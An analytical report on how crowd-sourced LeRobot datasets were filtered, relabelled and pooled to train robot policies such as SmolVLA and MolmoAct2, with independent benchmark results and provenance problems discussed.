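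In a fourth task, an SO-101 arm had to put a small pink lego brick into a transparent box. SmolVLA scored 90% and ACT scored 70%. When the brick started in positions missing from the demonstrations, SmolVLA scored 50% and ACT 40%. The community pool contained no SO-101 recordings, so this is modest evidence that what the model learned on the older arm carried over to the SO-101.

The results do not show whether the cleaning mattered, because they compare 481 filtered, relabelled datasets with standardised camera names against no community data at all. To measure what relabelling adds, the team would have had to pretrain a second model on the same datasets with their original descriptions, and the filters and camera names would have needed similar tests. The team ran many ablations, which are tests that change one part of a system at a time, but these concern the model's design, and they all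 use LIBERO and models without robot pretraining. SmolVLA's headline simulation scores, 87.3% on LIBERO and 57.3% on another benchmark, Meta-World, also come from models trained without community data.

### Independent tests in 2026

Two university groups have since tested SmolVLA on SO-101 arms, and it did much worse than in the original paper. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, built a test rig for about $1,050 with a photographer's light box, standard cameras and reference images for placing the objects. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, trained seven policies on all 500, and ran each policy five times per task. A second set of eight tasks varied details such as a plate's colour or how many times the arm had to shake a pepper pot.

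In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested policies on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials of each.

| Test | Trials per policy | SmolVLA | ACT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, familiar tasks | 50 | 26% | 18% | 34% | 54% |
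| Huang and colleagues, changed tasks | 40 | 30% | 7.5% | 30% | 35% |
| Yu and Qiu | 80 | 32.5% | 33.75% | Not tested | 56.25% |

π0.5, the successor to π0, came first each time. SmolVLA beat ACT clearly on the changed tasks and by only four successes in 50 on the familiar ones. In Yu and Qiu's test it finished one success behind ACT, which amounts to a tie. It also seldom recovered from its mistakes. Yu and Qiu counted 31 occasions on which SmolVLA could have recovered after something went wrong, and it managed to once, while π0.5 did so on 8 of 26.

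These figures conflict with the original results less than they seem to. Both groups counted only completed tasks, with no credit for a good grasp, and several of their tasks are much harder than putting a cube in a box. On the simplest tasks, SmolVLA scored closer to the original 75%, moving the pen in 70% of trials and putting bread on a plate in three out of five. Nearly every policy failed at tasks that required counting, such as lifting a bowl a set number of times. Both groups also tested on the SO-101, which the community pool did not include, and Huang and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, a fifth as many as the SmolVLA team.

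The rig was probably not the problem. Huang and colleagues had someone with no experience of it build a copy at another site, where SmolVLA scored 44% on five of the familiar tasks, compared with 40% on the original rig.

Neither group trained a SmolVLA without community data, so neither tested whether the uploads help. Their results suggest that 98 hours of uploads is not enough to make a small model reliable on these arms, and that SmolVLA's lead over π0 in the original paper depended on the tasks. Comparisons have also shifted to newer policies. Hickok's simulated SO-101 benchmark, from October 2026, ranks nine learned policies but does not include SmolVLA.

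### Automating the clean-up

The SmolVLA team cleaned its data partly with a model and partly by hand. In its May 2025 post, Hugging Face announced that it had started developing an automatic curation pipeline for community datasets. According to the post, VLMs can fill in missing task descriptions, although a description from the person who made the recording is still better. The company also suggested using VLMs or other vision models to identify camera views, because sorting them by hand is slow and error-prone.

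A small team can run automatic relabelling on thousands of datasets, far more than anyone could caption by hand. Automatic camera sorting would save even more work, but it would remove the one step in SmolVLA's preparation that seems to have required a person to look at every dataset.

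## The pooled collections, versions 1 to 3

Other teams can skip some of this clean-up because Hugging Face has published three collections of community datasets for training robot policies, named community_dataset_v1, v2 and v3. Each is a single Hub repository containing copies of users' datasets, so a team can download hundreds of people's recordings at once. According to *Survey*, there was no v4 as of August 2026.

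The collections' version numbers are separate from those of the LeRobot format. The datasets in the v3 collection, for example, are in format version 2.1.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 128 | 340 | 791 |
| Contributors | 55 | 117 | 235 |
| Episodes | 11,132 | 6,325 | 50,622 |
| Frames | 5.1 million | 5.0 million | 26.0 million |
| Hours | 46.9 | 46.6 | 251.5 |
| Robots | SO-100 | SO-100 | 46 types |

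*VLAb*, Hugging Face's code repository for training VLAs on these collections, rounds the v2 figures given on the collection's own page, *Community Dataset v2*. That page claims "advanced quality filtering and validation" but gives no thresholds and doesn't describe the filters. For v1, however, Hugging Face names its criteria and says that people checked the task descriptions.

The v3 collection is much larger and more varied. Its page, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, describes it as a "completely new batch" of data, so it should not repeat the recordings in v1 and v2. Most of it still comes from SO arms. The metadata lists 46 robot types, but some robots appear under more than one name. The SO-100 appears as both "so100" and "so100_follower", and the SO-101 has a similar pair. These four names cover 575 datasets, or 73% of the collection. In *Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101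 Multi-Task Manipulation*, the developer justinstrong counted 29,677 episodes in them, about 59% of the total. The rest come from other single arms, two-armed robots, arms on wheels and a few humanoids.

### How much of SmolVLA's training set is public

Shukor and colleagues promised to release SmolVLA's training data. Hugging Face now offers v1 and v2 for this purpose and calls them "almost exact datasets" in VLAb.

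| | v1 and v2 together | SmolVLA's training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 468 | 481 | 97% |
| Episodes | 17,457 | About 22,900 | 76% |
| Frames | 10.1 million | 10.6 million | 96% |

Nearly all the datasets and frames seem to be present, but almost a quarter of the episodes are missing. For all these figures to be right, the 13 missing datasets would have to hold about 5,400 episodes, more than 400 each, averaging under three seconds. It is much more likely that one of the episode counts is wrong.

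The v2 page lists averages of 38.1 episodes and 0.28 hours per dataset, but dividing its totals by its 340 datasets gives 18.6 episodes and 0.14 hours. Dividing by 166 datasets instead gives both published averages. Hugging Face may have added up the episodes in only 166 of the 340 datasets, or only 166 may have usable recordings. Neither explanation fits all the figures. For example, if the totals left out half the datasets, v2 would probably have far more frames than the SmolVLA paper allows for. Counting the files would resolve the discrepancy.

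Even if the totals matched, SmolVLA's list and the pooled collections could contain different datasets. SmolVLA's list includes at least two dozen datasets from the account aractingi. v2 has 13 of them, and v1 can have at most four because aractingi isn't among its ten largest contributors. Several are therefore missing from the collections, though the team may have left out this account's resized duplicates on purpose.

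The labels may not match either, since the hand-edited descriptions in v1 may be newer than SmolVLA, and the v2 page does not mention relabelling. VLAb includes a file listing the pretraining datasets, which a researcher could compare with the list in the paper. VLAb's front page has no test results for a model retrained this way.

### From 851 datasets to 791

The v3 page gives the most detailed account of cleaning among the three collections. The team started with 851 datasets, tried to train on them, and dealt with the problems that came up.

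| Fault | Effect on training | What the team did | Datasets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing video files | Crashes on reaching the episode | Removed the datasets | About 15 to 20 |
| Wrong data types | Random crashes | Removed the datasets and made the loading code more tolerant | About 10 to 15 |
| Different numbers of cameras | Thousands of errors about image dimensions | Limited the model's input to three images | None listed |
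| Frame times slightly off | Small timing errors, but training continues | Used the closest frame | None listed |
| Failed format conversion | Not described | Fixed and reprocessed 16 datasets | None listed |

The camera errors came mostly from Hugging Face's own training code, which failed to pass along a setting for the maximum number of images, so datasets with two cameras and those with four produced inputs of different shapes. The team chose a maximum of three because most community datasets have two or three views.

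The timing errors are less serious than they sound. The training program reports one when the nearest video frame is more than a ten-thousandth of a second from the requested moment. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 thousandths of a second apart, so the nearest one is normally within about 17 thousandths, a gap that hardly matters for a slow arm. The team also kept datasets with other frame rates, which *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* says users should expect.

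The collection shrank by 60 datasets, but the two groups that the team removed account for only 25 to 35 of them. The page gives no reason for the other 25 to 35. Even if the team had dropped the 16 datasets with failed conversions, at least nine would still be unexplained. The page lists missing video as the main reason for removal, but it accounts for only a quarter to a third of the total. Some of the unexplained datasets may have been duplicates or empty, or someone may have rejected them after looking at the contents. The page doesn't name the removed datasets, so outsiders cannot check.

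Every fault in the log makes the training program crash or report an error or warning. Checking for these is a reasonable way to find broken files, but it won't catch a video of an arm putting a brick down beside the bowl instead of in it, or an episode with the wrong task description. The page has nothing about rewriting descriptions for v3, although this was a large part of the work on SmolVLA, so many of the uploaders' original labels are probably still there.

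The cleaning also missed some broken files. justinstrong found v3 datasets whose metadata overstated the number of frames in their tables, and training stopped with an error when the program looked for the missing frames. The v3 page includes a warning that using the datasets as they are will probably cause random errors. The download command on that page is also wrong because it fetches v1.

### Who supplied the recordings

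The ten largest contributors supplied 52% of the datasets in v1, 36% in v2 and 34% in v3. The largest in v3 is shuohsuan, with 57 datasets (7.2%), followed by villekuosmanen with 47 and LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon with 31. The 225 v3 contributors outside the top ten average a little over two datasets each.

Ranking contributors by episodes instead of datasets gives a different order. By justinstrong's count, 54 of shuohsuan's datasets hold only 540 episodes, about 1% of those in v3, all of the arm grasping a red cube. The account Loki0929 has 3,200 episodes of grasping coloured ducks, or about 6%, and VoicAndrei has 1,776 episodes of kitchen tasks. Neither account is on the page's list of top contributors, which ranks by number of datasets and ends at 16. Another 1,916 episodes, all from one contributor, have the description "Move the chess piece from red to blue".

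The better measure depends on how a team samples from the datasets during training, and VLAb lets users choose the method. If VLAb picks episodes at random, it draws Loki0929's duck episodes about six times as often as shuohsuan's cube episodes. If it gives every dataset an equal share, shuohsuan's 54 small datasets outweigh Loki0929's 16 or fewer. A curator who looks only at the published list of top contributors would miss Loki0929's larger share under random episode sampling.

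A person can also have several accounts, and a team can share one. In v1, the Hugging Face folder for the account roboticshack has dataset names that include "team-7", "team9", "team13" and "team16". At least four teams seem to have shared the account, probably at a hackathon, and their members' names do not appear. The 31 datasets from LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon probably have a similar history. Nobody can tell from a shared account who made a particular recording.

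### Copies of the copies

Hugging Face copied the users' files into its collections, so v1 holds its own version of each dataset. If an owner later replaces a video with a worse one, v1 keeps the video the team looked at. But if a hobbyist corrects a wrong label on their own page, anyone training on the collection will still get the wrong label until Hugging Face updates its copy. And if someone deletes a dataset because the videos show their living room, the videos stay in the collection until Hugging Face removes them.

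Other people have copied the collections. The account azaracla hosts *Community Dataset v1 (v3.0)*, a conversion of v1 to format version 3.0. The catalogue of Claru, a company that sells robot training data, lists several more copies. Its *LeWAM Community Dataset* entry covers a conversion of v2 by the user ehalicki, *Community Dataset v1 Pick-Place and Chess Raw Subset* covers a selection from v1, and *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* covers what seems to be a complete copy of v3.

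| Account | Source | Contents | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| azaracla | v1 | 119 datasets, 9,528 episodes | Converted to format 3.0, with some data dropped |
| zmfldlwx | v1 | 7,835 episodes | Selected pick-and-place, stacking, sorting and chess tasks |
| ehalicki | v2 | 321 datasets | Converted to format 3.0 |
| Johnbosco20 | v3 | 791 datasets, 50,622 episodes | Same totals as the original |
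| mcobzarenco | The v3 family of collections | 981 datasets, 52,507 episodes | Filtered and annotated |

A single recording from v1 could therefore exist in its author's repository, in v1, and in the copies by azaracla and zmfldlwx. If the author deletes the original, three copies remain in accounts the author may never have heard of. Hugging Face could remove the recording from v1, but the other two owners would have to notice and delete it from their copies. Neither the author nor Hugging Face can delete copies that people have downloaded to their own computers.

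The azaracla conversion has nine fewer datasets and 1,604 fewer episodes than v1, and its page does not list what was dropped or why. Nine average datasets from v1 would hold about 780 episodes, so either the missing ones were unusually large or other datasets lost episodes too. The page still describes the collection as the data that pretrained SmolVLA, although it is a reduced version of a partial release.

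### Tracing an episode to its author

The conversion by azaracla keeps v1's arrangement of folders by contributor, so each dataset's folder path gives the account and dataset name of the original. If a team trains a policy on the conversion and its robot keeps putting bricks down beside the bowl, the team could search the task descriptions for bricks and bowls, watch the matching videos, and trace any suspicious episodes to the account that uploaded them. It could then look at that account's other uploads and try to contact the owner.

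The path is almost the only link to a dataset's author. Dana Aubakirova, a Hugging Face employee, committed the copies in v1, so the commit history shows who assembled the collection but not who made the recordings. The Hub's "verified" badge on the latest commit likewise applies to the copying.

The team would next want to know whether the bad episodes were in the author's original upload or were introduced later. The quickest way to find out would be to compare the files with the original dataset at the exact commit that Hugging Face copied, but none of the pages for the three collections gives these commits. The azaracla page names v1 as its source but not which version of v1. *Survey* describes mcobzarenco's collection in some detail without mentioning source commits, though it leaves the full procedure to separate documentation. The index that justinstrong built for training records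 each episode's dataset path and number but has no field for the dataset version.

Without a recorded commit, the team has to compare the copy with the current version of the author's repository, or work back through its history using dates. Many differences will be harmless. Hugging Face edited descriptions in v1, and the conversion to format 3.0 rearranged the files, so they would not match even if every movement were the same. If the author has deleted the repository, the team can't make the comparison. A curator could avoid most of these problems by saving each dataset's commit identifier when copying it.

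All three collections use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows copying and modification as long as existing notices stay in place but doesn't require anyone to record a source version. The v2 and v3 pages also include a note that individual datasets may have further attribution requirements. Hugging Face removed a similar sentence and a short revision log from the v1 page.

The v3 page asks users to acknowledge everyone who created the original datasets, but it names only the top ten of the 235 contributors. A user who wants to credit the others, or ask one of them about a recording, would have to find them in the folder names. In practice people credit the collection as a whole. For example, the acknowledgements in justinstrong's write-up mention data "from 235 contributors" but name none of them.

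## MolmoAct2: four filters over 1,222 community datasets

In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab, released MolmoAct2, a VLA with about five billion parameters, eleven times as many as SmolVLA. Ai2 trained it partly on community uploads. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan et al., 2026) describes 1,222 LeRobot datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes, 19.8 million frames and about 184 hours of recording, nearly twice as many hours as SmolVLA's pool.

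Of the datasets, 921 come from the SO-100 arm, 299 from the SO-101, and two from an arm called MOSS. The average dataset has 31 episodes of about 17 seconds each, and about two-thirds of the datasets have two cameras.

### How much of the training is community data

Ai2 trained MolmoAct2 mainly on three collections of robot recordings. The largest is 720 hours of a pair of YAM arms folding clothes, clearing tables and doing similar jobs, which Ai2 recorded with the company Cortex AI. The second is a filtered version of DROID, about 330 hours long. The community recordings are the smallest collection, but Ai2 gave all three the same weight, so an hour of community recording comes up in training about four times as often as an hour of YAM recording.

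| Stage | Length | Community share | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tokenizer | 1 million movement sequences | 30% | The code that compresses movements |
| Pretraining | 200,000 steps | 27% of all examples, 30% of robot examples | The whole VLM |
| Post-training | 100,000 steps | Apparently the same mix | The VLM and a new action expert |
| Fine-tuning for SO arms | 100,000 steps | 100% | The whole model |
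| Fine-tuning for YAM or Franka arms | 100,000 steps | None | The whole model |

In pretraining, a tokenizer compresses each second of joint positions into a short string of symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, and the model learns to predict the next symbol. A tenth of the examples are ordinary images, videos and text, which help the model retain the abilities it had before robot training. Post-training adds an action expert that produces smooth movements by flow matching, as SmolVLA's does. The action expert trains only on robot examples, so community recordings make up 30% of its training data.

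Ai2 then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each type of robot. Ai2's model card, *MolmoAct2*, describes the general version as a starting point for further training and recommends the SO-100/101 copy for immediate use on an SO arm. The uploads had the most influence on this copy, since its last 100,000 training steps used no other data.

Community recordings could change more of MolmoAct2 than of SmolVLA, because SmolVLA's team froze its VLM while Ai2 updated MolmoAct2's on robot data in every stage. During post-training, Ai2 stopped the action expert's errors from altering the VLM, but the VLM kept learning from the movement symbols. A bad set of recordings could therefore affect how MolmoAct2 interprets an image of a bowl as well as how it moves the arm towards one.

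### Three filters that read the files

Fang and colleagues filtered the uploads in four steps. The first checks that each dataset has the required fields, valid numbers for the arm's state and actions, and no corrupt samples. This finds the kind of broken file that crashed training on Hugging Face's v3 collection. All 1,222 of the final datasets have exactly six state values and six action values, which excludes recordings of two arms working together.

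The next filter removes "eval-style" datasets. LeRobot can record an arm while a policy controls it, which helps users measure how often the policy succeeds. But these recordings contain the policy's own movements, including its mistakes, so a model trained on them copies another model instead of a person. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they identified these datasets. LeRobot users conventionally start their names with "eval", so the filter most likely relied on names. Recordings of a policy's failed attempts would probably get through if the dataset had an ordinary name.

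The third step checks each dataset's licence and "codebase", which is presumably the version of the LeRobot format that info.json stores as "codebase_version". Fang and colleagues don't list the licences or versions they accepted. The licence check is sensible for a project that publishes its training data, but it isn't much help in judging the recordings, since LeRobot's template can supply the licence without the uploader thinking about it.

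It's unclear how many datasets these three filters removed. The appendix starts with 1,660 dataset entries, and the last filter removed 438 of them, leaving 1,222. The earlier filters must therefore have run before the 1,660 were counted, or removed none of them. Cadene and colleagues had found more than 9,000 SO datasets on the Hub eight months earlier, so the 1,660 entries already excluded most of what was available.

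### Asking a model whether the robot succeeded

Only the last filter evaluates what the arm did. It uses *TOPReward* (2026), which scores robot videos with a VLM that was not specially trained to do so. Seven of the nine people who wrote *TOPReward* also worked on MolmoAct2, including Shirui Chen, who led the curation of the SO dataset.

The VLM receives the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing a particular task, such as putting a red brick in a bowl. The prompt asks whether the statement is true. An obvious approach would be to let the model write its answer and read it. *TOPReward* instead uses the probability that the model gives to the word "True" as the next word. This gives a graded score, so a model that is 90% confident and one that is 55% confident produce different results even though both would answer "True". The reward for the video up to time t is

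r = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

The logarithm makes every score zero or negative. A probability of 90% gives about −0.1, 50% gives −0.7 and 1% gives −4.6. The score applies to the video up to a chosen moment, so it should rise during an episode as the brick gets closer to the bowl. A filter would naturally use the score at the end, when the brick is either in the bowl or not.

*TOPReward* compared possible answer words and chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. With open models, it scored the prompt without chat formatting. Google's Gemini requires that formatting, which the paper suggests may partly explain why the method worked less well with Gemini.

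This fills a gap in SmolVLA's filtering, which could let through a well-filmed failure. A video of an arm dropping a cube ought to get a low score if its label is "put the cube in the box". The score still depends on the VLM's ability to see whether the cube went in, which can be difficult if the gripper blocks the camera. A perfect demonstration labeled "lerobot_test" could also score badly, because the label doesn't describe a task. The filter would then discard good recordings along with the failures, unless the team had replaced such labels before scoring.

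### Three episodes decide for the whole dataset

For each dataset, Fang and colleagues average the scores of "the last 3 sampled episodes" and keep the dataset only if the average is above a threshold. The gate cannot remove just the bad episodes from a mostly good dataset.

The gate scored at most three episodes per dataset, about a tenth of the average of 31. Across the 1,222 datasets that passed, that is no more than about 3,700 episodes, and the other 34,000 or so were admitted based on those scores. In a dataset of 50 episodes, the usual minimum that Hugging Face recommends, 47 were not scored. The phrase "last 3 sampled" is also ambiguous. If it means the last three episodes the user recorded, they may be better than the rest because the user had the most practice by then.

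Because the score is an average of logarithms, one clear failure lowers it sharply. If the VLM is 90% sure that two of the episodes succeeded but gives the third only a 1% chance, the average is −1.6, far worse than the −0.7 that a dataset would get if the VLM were 50% sure about all three. So the gate should be fairly good at rejecting a dataset when one of its sampled episodes is an obvious failure, but it may also reject a good dataset because the user knocked something over in one sampled episode.

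Fang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of a collection of datasets that human auditors had judged to be high quality. This avoids guessing what a good score is, since the scores mean little on their own and would change with a different VLM. But the paper doesn't give the threshold, the number of audited datasets or the auditors' criteria, so another team would have to choose its own examples and might end up with a different threshold.

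Of the 1,660 candidates, 74% passed, even though the pass mark was the average score of the good datasets. If those datasets' scores were spread evenly around the average, half of them would fail. A few audited datasets may have had very low scores, which pull down an average of logarithms a long way. The earlier filters may also have already removed the worst uploads, or the score may not separate carefully made datasets from ordinary ones very well. A chart of both groups' scores would have shown which explanation is right.

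### A new instruction for every episode

Many of the uploaders' task descriptions, such as "Test run", were as poor as the ones the SmolVLA team found. Fang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM, to replace the descriptions with a new instruction for each episode, so an episode that differs from the rest of its dataset can have its own label. The SmolVLA team seems to have relabelled whole datasets instead.

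Qwen receives 12 evenly spaced frames from each camera whose picture isn't frozen, or about one every 1.5 seconds in an average episode. The prompt describes the videos as different angles of the same attempt and gives the uploader's original description as the task. Qwen must write a command that begins with an action verb and covers everything the arm does, paying attention to the colour and position of the objects. The prompt includes a warning that the arm may be pushing something instead of holding it, and Qwen should mention a grasp only if the wrist camera shows one and the gripper is closed. This check isn't possible for every recording, because 230 of the datasets have only one camera.

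For each instruction, the program also draws a random number between 5 and 25, with low numbers more likely, and the prompt asks for almost exactly that many words. This trains the robot policy on both short and long commands. But asking for 25 words about an arm moving one cube might lead Qwen to add details that aren't in the video.

As with SmolVLA's relabelling, a wrong original description can mislead the model. Telling the model to study how the scene changes should help, as should giving it 12 frames instead of a few. Fang and colleagues don't report how often the new labels were correct.

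MolmoAct2 reports that the number of distinct labels across all the project's robot data rose from 71,121 to 146,485, or from 22% to 46% of the total. The proportional increase was much larger for the SO recordings, from 707 to 16,205, because many uploaders had used the same few phrases or a single description for a whole session.

A larger number of distinct labels doesn't necessarily mean better labels. The YAM recordings cover about 28 tasks and had 34 distinct instructions before Qwen rewrote them and 11,448 afterwards. The recorded actions didn't change, so nearly all the increase comes from wording, plus details such as an object's colour. Varied wording is useful because a person might ask for the same thing in many ways, but the count doesn't measure whether Qwen replaced "test" with an accurate description.

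The paper's summary of the final dataset gives a second figure for the SO labels, 12,818 distinct instructions. The two figures probably describe different sets of episodes. If 16,205 labels are 34% of the total, the total was about 47,700 episodes, some 9,600 more than in the final dataset. The 438 rejected datasets would hold about that many if they averaged 22 episodes each. If the extra episodes came from those datasets, Qwen rewrote the labels before the TOPReward gate ran, and the gate may have used the new labels. In that case, recordings labeled "lerobot_test" would not have been penalized for that label, but a VLM would have been judging each video against a description that another VLM had written from the same video.

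### A list of datasets instead of a copy

Ai2 released the model's weights on 5 May and its training code and data on 28 May, by which time people had downloaded MolmoAct2 files more than 400,000 times, according to Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026). *MolmoAct2, in depth* (2026), a blog post apparently by the same developer who counted the SO datasets in August, describes the community data release as a 3.46-megabyte download. The download lists every dataset that Ai2 kept, by username and dataset name, and includes a table of new labels for each one. The videos and joint positions stay in the users' own repositories, unlike in Hugging Face's pooled collections.

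This has some advantages for the people who made the recordings. Their names are on the list, and if they delete a dataset, Ai2's release doesn't keep a public copy. The drawback for anyone training on the data is that the contents can change. The new labels are matched to episodes by number, so if a user deletes episode 12 and uploads the dataset again, the label for the old episode 12 may end up on what used to be episode 13. The blog post recommends checking the episode counts first. A commit identifier for each dataset would be safer, but the post's description of the release doesn't mention any.

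Ai2's pipeline relies much more on software than SmolVLA's. The SmolVLA team manually sorted the cameras and checked video quality. Ai2 instead shuffled the camera order from one episode to the next during training, so that the model wouldn't depend on the wrist camera always coming first. People at Ai2 seem to have judged recordings only when they audited the good datasets for the threshold. Ai2 could therefore handle two and a half times as many datasets, and it checked for success, which Shukor and colleagues don't mention doing. However, MolmoAct2's training set may include many datasets that no one at Ai2 has ever looked at.

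### Results on a real SO-100

Fang and colleagues tested the SO-100/101 version of MolmoAct2 on an SO-100 arm without giving it any demonstrations from the test set-up. The model handled objects it hadn't seen in training, using a wrist camera and one outside camera. The main text describes the outside camera's position as random, while the appendix describes it as fixed. Both descriptions would be true if the team picked a position at random and then left the camera there.

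There were five tasks, with 15 trials each. Reaching the object earned a quarter of a point, picking it up earned half, and placing it correctly earned the full point. As in SmolVLA's original tests, a score is therefore not a success rate. MolmoAct2's 33.3% on putting a block in a box could mean five completed placements, or ten trials in which the arm picked up the block but didn't place it in the box.

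| Task | SmolVLA | π0, fine-tuned on community data | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork on plate | 3.3% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Stack blocks | 5.0% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Tissues in basket | 0.0% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Pen on notebook | 3.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Block in box | 0.0% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Average | 2.3% | 45.3% | 56.7% |

MolmoAct2 came first on four tasks and had the best average, but most of its lead over π0 comes from the fork and tissue tasks. π0 was far better at putting a block in a box, which is odd given how common that kind of task is in community recordings. With only fifteen trials per task, the 11-point difference in the averages might be much larger or smaller in a repeat.

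SmolVLA scored too low to have placed a single object correctly, because one full placement would have earned 6.7% on its task. The comparison is harsh because Fang and colleagues ran SmolVLA without any task demonstrations, while Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of each task before testing it. The two policies that did reasonably well had both been trained extensively on SO recordings, but they were also much larger than SmolVLA.

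The Franka version of MolmoAct2 averaged 87.1% on five other tasks, also without extra demonstrations. The Franka recordings came from laboratories, and Ai2 kept only episodes marked as successful, so better data may be part of the reason. But the Franka is also a better arm, the tasks were different, and most Franka tasks counted only complete successes. Ai2 included the Franka results in its announcement but not the SO-100 ones. *MolmoAct2, in depth* reports a search in August that found no independent tests on SO-100 arms.

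The SO recordings in MolmoAct2's training data use an older joint calibration than LeRobot 0.5.0 and later, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *MolmoAct2 Policy*. Between the two calibrations, the shoulder's direction is reversed, and the zero points of the shoulder and elbow differ by 90 degrees. Without a correction, an arm running the model may move the wrong way. Hugging Face's converted version of the model includes the correction.

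The same change could cause trouble for future pools. Recordings in both conventions have six valid numbers per frame, so they would all pass a check of the file's structure, and their videos would look normal. A team that mixed old and new recordings without converting them would teach its model that the same numbers mean two different positions.

### What the community data and the filters added

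Fang and colleagues didn't measure how much the community data helped. Their ablations, all on LIBERO's simulated tasks, compare VLMs, ways of connecting the VLM to the action expert, fine-tuning methods and uses of depth information. They don't include a model trained without the SO recordings, without the TOPReward gate or with the uploaders' original labels.

The real-robot comparison doesn't fill the gap. Fang and colleagues describe the π0 baseline as fine-tuned on the same SO-100/101 dataset, so the difference between it and MolmoAct2 reflects the models and their earlier training more than the recordings. But they credit the baseline to DePi, a 2025 project that may have used an earlier selection of the data.

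A complete test would repeat all three training stages, which took 5,760 GPU-hours for pretraining, 2,304 for post-training and 1,152 for fine-tuning for the SO arms. A smaller test would repeat only the fine-tuning, once with the original labels and once with the 438 rejected datasets put back. Each run would take an eighth of the GPU-hours of the full training, but the test would probably understate the effect, because the starting model would already have learned from the filtered and relabelled data. Ai2 has published enough for another group to try the original labels, as long as the datasets are still on the Hub. Restoring the rejected datasets would be harder, because Ai2's list names the datasets it kept but, going by the blog post's description, not the ones it rejected.

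## Two small-team filters: contributor caps and an AI judge

MolmoAct2's success filter scored at most three episodes from each dataset, and Fang and colleagues describe no limit on how much of the training set one person could supply. Two much smaller projects each addressed one of these gaps. StrongRoboticsLab, an account on the Hub, capped each contributor at 200 episodes. The developer mcobzarenco used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to label the recordings in a large pool. Both projects self-published their results without peer review.

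### Adapting π0.5 to the SO-100

StrongRoboticsLab started from π0.5, which came first in both university tests of SO-101 policies. π0.5 had trained on research robots such as the Franka but never on an SO-100. justinstrong, who wrote up the project, froze the VLM, as the SmolVLA team had, and set out to train only the action expert, which has 693 million of the model's 3.6 billion parameters.

A user reported on Physical Intelligence's GitHub page that after fine-tuning on 250 episodes of a single task, π0.5 stopped following instructions and replayed the movements it had memorised. To avoid this, justinstrong wanted recordings of as many different tasks as possible, and took them from Hugging Face's v3 collection.

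| Step | Datasets left | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
| The v3 collection | 791 | 50,622 |
| SO-100 and SO-101 arms only | 575 | 29,677 |
| Two cameras and six joint values | 427 | Not given |
| Standard video format, all files present | 381 | 14,620 |
| Length limits and task cap | Not given | 13,043 |
| Contributor cap | 376 | 10,155 |

The camera rule removed 148 datasets, more than any later step. The rule was for convenience, because π0.5 matches cameras by name and datasets with one, three or four cameras would each have needed special handling. The project also treats every dataset's first camera as the view of the table and its second as the wrist camera, but justinstrong doesn't describe checking this. If an uploader's cameras are in the opposite order, the model would get a close-up of the gripper in place of the table view.

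The remaining datasets had to have 480-by-640-pixel video at 30 frames a second. Some of the v3 metadata overstates the number of frames, which had already caused errors in justinstrong's training, so the project's script then opens every table, counts the rows and confirms that both video files exist. This takes about two minutes for the whole collection.

Together, these two steps removed 46 datasets. About 92% of the SO datasets use the standard video format, so if the same is true of the 427, roughly 34 failed on format and about a dozen had broken files. The script doesn't check what the videos show.

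### Two caps of 200 episodes

The caps deal with uneven contributions. For example, one person contributed all 1,916 episodes of moving a chess piece. If training sampled episodes at random, this one move would come up as often as everything from about 47 of the smaller contributors combined.

The task cap keeps at most 200 randomly chosen episodes per task description, so the chess task loses at least 1,716 episodes. The contributor cap then applies the same limit to each account. All the chess episodes came from one account, so either cap alone would have limited them. The task cap alone could have left Loki0929 with 800 episodes and VoicAndrei with all 1,776, because their recordings are spread over several tasks.

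| Recordings | Episodes | Most left after the task cap | Most left after the contributor cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess piece, one account | 1,916 | 200 | 200 |
| Loki0929, four duck tasks | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |
| VoicAndrei, nine kitchen tasks | 1,776 | 1,776 | 200 |
| shuohsuan, one red-cube task | 540 | 200 | 200 |

The published totals don't quite fit this account. The length limits and the task cap together removed 1,577 episodes, but the chess task alone should have lost more than that. Some of the 1,916 chess episodes had probably been removed earlier, perhaps because of their cameras, or one of the counts is wrong.

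The contributor cap removed more data than the task cap. It affected only 16 accounts, but these held about 47% of the episodes before the cap and 32% after it. The other 170 contributors average 41 episodes each.

justinstrong chose 200 because of a study of how SmolVLA's success on an SO-100 task grows with the number of demonstrations. It rose from 18% with 20 episodes to 45% with 50, 68% with 100 and 76% with 200. The gains clearly shrink, though the quoted figures stop at 200 and can't show that they end there. They also concern the number of episodes per task, which makes 200 a sensible task cap but is no guide to how much one person should contribute. Someone who recorded 20 tasks with 50 episodes each would keep about ten of each, although varied recordings are what the project wanted.

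The task cap also goes by exact wording, so "grasp the red cube" and "pick up the red cube" count as different tasks and can have 200 episodes each. The final set has 215 descriptions, and 71 involve picking up and placing cubes. justinstrong doesn't mention rewriting descriptions.

Neither filter was meant to stop attackers. The caps limit each account to about 2% of the final episodes, but one person can open several accounts.

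### No test on a robot

The write-up doesn't support the claim in the project's abstract that the model can follow "arbitrary natural language manipulation instructions" on an SO-100. Its only training result comes from a 100-step trial on one desktop graphics card, meant to check that the training code worked. The model's prediction error fell from 0.408 to about 0.290. The trial used four samples per step, or 400 out of 4.9 million.

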